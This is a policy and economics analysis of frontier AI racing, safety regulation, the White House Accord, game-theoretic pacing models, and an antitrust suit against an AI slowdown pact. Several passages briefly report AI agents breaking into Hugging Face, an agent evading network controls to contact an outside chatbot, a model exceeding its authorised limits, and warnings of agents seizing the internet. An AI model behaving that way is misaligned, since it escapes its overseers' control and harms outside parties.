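Some of the paper's other conclusions would suit the companies already in front. In the model, more competitors mean more speed and more risk, so mergers can make the race safer. Below the critical number of companies, giving each one more resources also reduces the risk, because it then has enough for both speed and safety. A leader could use either result to argue against helping new entrants. The model is much less informative about what customers would lose from having fewer suppliers. A cautious public project also has value in the model, since it would add a competitor without adding to the pressure for speed.

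### Minimum standards and waiting periods

A shared rule can require companies to reach a certain level of safety, or simply to wait. Qi compares the two in a model where an AI system becomes better and safer the longer its developer works on it, but by less each month. The first company to release gets the larger share of the market. The paper is preliminary, and no journal has reviewed it.

Suppose a system gets about two-thirds of the way to perfection in its first year, future income loses 10% of its value a year, and the first company gets 70% of the market. By Qi's formulas, a company without rivals would release after about 29 months. With a rival, it takes less than five months for releasing first to become worth more than following, and the system is then only about a third of the way to perfection. A minimum standard solves this problem directly by barring the sale of any system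 that falls short of it.

Qi has both companies release at that early moment. This is hard to accept, because each would get half the market for a poor product, and either could earn more by letting the other go first and releasing a better one later. The equations fit better with one early release and one late one. The first product on sale would still be unfinished, so the case for a standard holds.

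Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes released systems worse, but by Qi's own equations it should only delay them. Qi argues that companies would announce that their systems are ready earlier, to keep their place in the queue, and a developer must stop improving its system when it announces. But a fixed delay postpones the first company's income and the follower's equally, so it should not change when a company wants to announce.

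A waiting period without testing would achieve little. In Choi and colleagues' model, waiting is valuable because tests reveal which systems are dangerous and companies keep those off the market. A rule that delays release for testing and blocks systems that fail removes the advantage of being first for as long as the test lasts.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a minimum standard for frontier models. Since August 2025, companies that offer a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers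 must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

Developers bear the direct cost of safety rules, while businesses that build on the models get information they might otherwise have to find out themselves. Much of the cost is the same however many users a model has, so it is a heavier burden on small developers. The leaders were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before the law required it, but for a follower that had skipped this work, the duties are a new expense.

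The threshold has the opposite effect. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six calculations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all below the threshold. Other training also counts, so V4-Pro may well exceed it, and the European Commission can place a smaller model in the stricter category. Still, a leader that trains with far more computing power will face the stricter duties automatically, while an efficient follower a few months behind may not.

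That gap may widen, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling, perhaps tenfold a year. A fixed threshold will then fail to cover models that would have been at the frontier when lawmakers chose it. For now, the stricter duties affect leaders more than efficient followers. They protect incumbents mainly from rivals that are large enough to exceed the threshold but have few customers to spread compliance costs over.

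Qi points out two other weaknesses. European standards bodies have repeatedly been late in writing the technical standards that the Act relies on, and a company that doesn't know what it must do to comply may simply be delayed. A company can also release first in countries without such rules, losing European customers for a while but possibly keeping most of the advantage of being early.

### Illinois and the revenue threshold

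Illinois's SB 315 requires audits only for developers with revenue above a threshold, and those developers pay for them. Because small companies are exempt, the rule doesn't protect incumbents from start-ups the way an audit requirement for all developers would.

California's SB 53 requires safety disclosures but no testing, and its stricter duties start at revenue of $500 million a year. If those duties included a $5 million audit, it would cost a company at the threshold 1% of its annual revenue, while a company just below would pay nothing. Anthropic, with annualized revenue of $81 billion in October 2026, would pay less than 0.01%. Relative to revenue, the burden is heaviest for a company that has just passed the threshold, which is often a follower trying to catch up.

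Revenue is also a poor indicator of which company has the most capable model. Anthropic earned $386 million in 2024, the year it first took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A $500 million revenue threshold would have exempted it and covered Google, which was behind it. The exemption would matter less today, because the two leading companies each earn tens of billions of dollars a year, but a well-funded newcomer with few customers could reach the frontier while earning less than the threshold.

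An audit changes the race only if its result can stop a release. An audit after release may reveal poor safety work and embarrass the company, but the company has already gained whatever it could from being first. If the auditor must approve a model before it goes on sale, the audit works as a minimum standard, and companies above the revenue threshold lose time relative to those below it.

### The White House Accord

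President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. On 3 December, officials met representatives of SpaceX (the parent of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for some of its commitments. CNA (2026) reports the White House's account of what they agreed.

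| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, so that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

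The auditors may start work a month before the standards are due. Those standards are also "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. An auditor could then confirm that a company followed its own rules without showing that they were as strict as a rival's. Two companies could both pass even if one tested far less, which could let it release sooner.

The companies pay for the auditors and the staff, but the cost is tiny for businesses of this size, and none of the four commitments makes them delay a model. The accord therefore does little to change the gain from going first. It could still help indirectly if the audits let each company see that its rivals were being careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. But an auditor that reports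 only to its client's board does little to reveal those capabilities to rivals.

Leaders and followers have both signed, so among the signatories the accord favours neither. The nearest competitor outside the accord was Moonshot, whose best model was just over four months behind the leader in Epoch's September data. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the other Chinese companies in that comparison, have not signed either. If the signatories' controls ever slowed their releases, these three companies could use the time to catch up.

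## The agreement to pace the frontier and the lawsuit against it

The White House Accord commits its signatories to audits and internal controls but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. On 12 September 2026, two and a half weeks before the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that AI companies slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the name xAI now uses) endorsed it the same day. Six days later, four customers sued all four companies, claiming the competitors had made an illegal agreement.

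### From solo promises to a joint proposal

OpenAI made an early promise of restraint in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI, as the follower, would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival met these conditions.

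In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described safety as the kind of collective action problem that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues later modelled. They thought companies would cooperate more readily if they trusted one another, shared the gains, lost little when a rival cheated, gained little by cheating themselves, and all suffered if everyone cheated.

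In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No leading company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced xAI four months later.

Companies found it easier to share warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people misusing them, and dangerous capabilities. For example, if one company discovers a wording that gets past its model's safeguards, the others can check whether it works on their models. A company gives up little by sharing a warning, because it doesn't help a rival build a better model and nobody has to delay a release.

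Developers give up much more by slowing down. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). A month later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Most leads have lasted only weeks, so Anthropic would seldom have such a lead.

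According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and 1,386 of them had signed it by mid-September. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support an international effort to pace development.

Amodei's essay went further by asking the companies to act before governments did. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he warned that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists his three steps as outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination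 on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment and said he also wanted to pace the frontier. Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right".

### Did rivals gain when OpenAI paused?

OpenAI had already held back some of its work after its agents broke into the start-up Hugging Face that July. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

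OpenAI didn't visibly fall behind. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI scored the model at 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), above the previous record of 162.5, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But OpenAI was already testing Astra in early August, so most of the work on it probably came before the pause. Even a full two-week delay wouldn't show in the scores, because the frontier moves 14 points a year, or about half a point in two weeks, and the index is uncertain by 2 or 3 points.

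Anthropic was also holding back, which makes the comparison harder. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI announced a much broader pause, after an agent in a training run got around its network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. That month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, took first place on another combined benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The model came out before OpenAI's new pause, so the pause can't explain the result, but it may have kept Anthropic in front for longer.

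OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the quarter that included both pauses, so its customers didn't leave in large numbers either. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI had a strong model ready to sell. We can learn little from them about the cost of a slowdown lasting many months, which Amodei wanted the companies to share.

### When two companies would rather hold back

In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time, at a rate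 called the hazard, and would end both companies' profits for good. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. When both advance together, both profits therefore grow at α − β. The companies discount future profits at a rate r. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, two companies that start level on it can expect these values, per unit of current profit:

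- Both pace forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + hazard)

Suppose time is in years, r is 0.5, α − β is 0.3 and g is 0.4. Then pacing is worth 1 / 0.38, or 2.63.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Both pace | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 2.63 | 3.33 |
| 0.18 | 16% | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 2.63 | 2.22 |

At a hazard of 0.10, pacing can't last. A company that races gets at least 3.33 whatever its rival does, and more if the rival is slower. Above 0.18, both would be better off pacing, but this alone doesn't lead either of them to do it. Suppose the hazard is 0.25, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, and each company has to choose one speed forever. The paper's assumptions then give a company these payoffs:

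| | Rival races | Rival paces |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 2.22 | 3.03 |
| Pace | 1.33 | 2.63 |

A company does better by racing whether its rival races or paces. If it paces alone, it loses ground to its rival and is no safer, because the danger depends on the leading company.

Pacing becomes possible because companies can watch each other and change speed. If one starts racing and the other immediately does the same, neither gains a lead, and the one that started ends up with a payoff of 2.22 instead of 2.63. Each then has good reason to keep pacing, as long as it expects the other to respond this way. If each expects the other to race regardless, both race, and neither can do better by slowing down alone.

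Fudenberg and Koh show that both outcomes are equilibria when the hazard lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which here is between 0.18 and 0.30. In an equilibrium, neither company gains by changing only its own plan. Above 0.30, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company slightly ahead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

Faster safety research lowers both limits. If g were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the limits would be 0.12 and 0.20, so at a hazard of 0.25 only pacing would survive. Safety research helps mostly because it lets companies that pace grow faster, so they give up less by not racing.

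### Why the leader waits and the follower races

Companies rarely have equal capabilities. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it catches up with the leader. This adds no danger, since danger depends only on the leader's capability, and the follower's profit rises as the gap closes. The leader keeps pacing because the follower will start pacing too once it catches up. If the leader is at the safety threshold and six months of full-speed work ahead, it moves at 0.4 of full speed while the follower moves at full speed, and the gap closes in ten months.

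The leader therefore gives up its first-mover advantage in exchange for an end to the danger. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.25, the formulas imply that it would wait if its lead were shorter than about 15 months of full-speed work, and race forever if it were longer. Leads since GPT-4 have been well below that. On this argument, an agreement to pace is easier to reach while the companies are close together, and a leader whose AI greatly sped up its research might lose interest in one.

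Starting late also makes pacing harder. If two equally advanced companies are already above the threshold, pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up. In the same example, they would pause only if catching up took less than about six months. Otherwise they would rather keep racing and earn what they could before a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case in which a model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the other company only after a fixed delay. A company can race in secret during that delay, because its rival can respond only to what it sees. With a six-month delay, the company would build a lead of almost four months of full-speed work before its rival noticed, and it would keep that lead while both raced.

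How much the delay matters depends on the hazard. The formula implies that pacing could survive a delay of about two years at a hazard of 0.25, but less than six months at 0.20. OpenAI announced its o3 model almost four months before releasing it and must have been working on it for longer. Hidden models are therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the hazard is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay. Placing evaluators inside companies was the first of Amodei's steps, and it doesn't require the companies to agree on a speed.

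The model differs most from reality in assuming that both companies know the hazard and can see where the threshold is. In reality, one company might put the hazard at 0.10 and its rival at 0.25, and the first would race however trustworthy the second was. Nobody can measure the threshold either. The model also has only two companies, so it doesn't show what happens if a third refuses to slow down. On the other hand, its companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and real companies with any concern for the public would find pacing easier to sustain.

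### Trust, more rivals and catching up during a pause

*Racing to Ruin*, published by Fudenberg and Koh in July, assumes that a company that stops can't start again and that the danger comes from developing AI, not from having it. If each company sees at once when the other stops, they race only until each would be better off stopping even if its rival went no further. If there is a short delay, each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can expect the other to respond quickly if it stops.

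Some companies may also be unsure whether their rival would ever stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a moderate amount, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because a company loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops. In the September paper, by contrast, seeing a rival's progress sooner either helps pacing or has no effect. The difference matters for outside evaluators, who might do little good between companies that don't yet trust each other at all.

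*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies developing AI from the point where it automates the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper's contribution is the comparison, which shows how much more slowly the same companies would develop AI if they chose their speed together.

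In Gan's model, a company achieves much less by slowing alone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Because the supply of computing power keeps growing, halving the share that goes to research delays the end from 18 months to only 22. Companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, publication is slower and incomplete, and rivals abroad can read it too.

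A pause among American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that halts while a follower six months behind keeps going. The follower's progress slows as the gap closes, because much of it comes from copying the leader and there is less left to copy. The paper again uses an assumption from the AI Futures Project's scenario, that the follower takes 12 months to catch up, which implies that copying accounts for about 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

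A leader that pauses is safer than the size of its lead would indicate if Chinese developers depend on distillation as much as American officials believe, and less safe if those developers do most of the work themselves.

Gan then asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasted, the faster a cheating country could reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other would have to respond. Detecting cheating early enough would require more and more monitoring, which would eventually cost more than the agreement was worth. In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. Halving monitoring costs extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling them rules it out from the start. These figures rest on assumed values for what each country would gain, so they show only that monitoring costs could matter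 a great deal. Time helps the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because safety research keeps advancing, but in Gan's it also helps a country that wants to cheat.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They want a court order against the agreement and three times any damages they can prove (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

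The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will get less for their money if the models improve more slowly than they would under competition. They accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own. They object to the companies agreeing to do it together, which they call a "shortcut" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

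The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies that day as acceptance, and cites the July statement as a sign that coordination began earlier. It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

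The plaintiffs say this sequence proves that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. That is a fair reading of Altman's remark, but a company that wanted to obey the law would also ask publicly for permission.

The companies could answer that they never made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Praising an essay doesn't commit a company to a release date. Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' best evidence that the companies did more than praise the essay, but it doesn't show whether they were planning releases together or only testing models together, which is very different.

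They could also argue that the essay hasn't slowed anything down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published the essay, and OpenAI's pauses followed its own security failures. If the essay caused no slowdown, subscribers haven't lost anything, although they might still seek an order to prevent a future one.

Arguing that the slowdown was necessary for safety would be riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The AI companies could try to distinguish their case by showing that safety is part of what customers are buying, but they would still have to explain why each company couldn't provide that safety on its own.

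So far the court has dealt with a narrower dispute. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026), and a judge refused SpaceXAI's request in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling keeps the four companies together as defendants but doesn't decide whether they made an agreement or whether it would be illegal.

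### Whether safety cooperation needs an exemption

Current and former antitrust officials mostly opposed a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any frontier company with a specific concern.

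Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could usually share technical details about cyberattacks, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. The agencies contrasted these details with information about prices, output, costs and business plans. The Frontier Model Forum's warnings fit easily into the permitted category. An agreement on when to release models, or how much to spend on training them, concerns the things on which rivals are supposed to compete.

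The law firm Vinson & Elkins takes a similar view. It considers joint safety tests lawful under the rule of reason, by which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But it regards the rule as a weak defence for a pact to slow innovation, because such a pact comes close to an agreement to produce less. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), a Spanish-language column, reports this view but argues that competition is not an end in itself and should give way to the safety of humanity. It also argues that the state should resolve the conflict instead of leaving it to companies or a private lawsuit, and notes that the government brought the companies together for the White House Accord without giving them any immunity.

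Guidance is the usual compromise. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Guidance tells companies what the agencies will do, and courts may find it persuasive, but it can't stop private plaintiffs like those in Buist from suing.

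Critics as different as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, both cited by Fudenberg and Koh, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. An agreement between the companies could also benefit incumbents, because slowing down saves money. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model pay nothing to develop AI, but real ones spend billions, so they could profit from slowing together even if AI posed no danger. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, companies have a similar incentive to do less research when they choose the amount jointly and little of it leaks to rivals. The legal protection for Sematech's members covered research they did together, whereas the alleged AI agreement would have companies do less research.

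But a pact alone does little to protect a lead. While the four companies held back, Moonshot, Meta and others outside the agreement could catch up, and the followers inside it would have every reason to race until they drew level. Incumbents would be much safer if the law also imposed requirements that outsiders couldn't meet, which is why Ferguson objected to combining regulation with an exemption. A rule that every developer could afford to follow would protect incumbents less. It would also bind companies that never agreed to slow down, and it would not depend on deals between competitors.

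In another lawsuit, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger the public. The chief executives of three of the four Buist defendants had called for a slower pace, and all four companies are now being sued both for allegedly agreeing to slow down and for failing to stop. An order in the non-profits' favour would halt development at five rivals without any agreement between them, but developers outside the case could continue.
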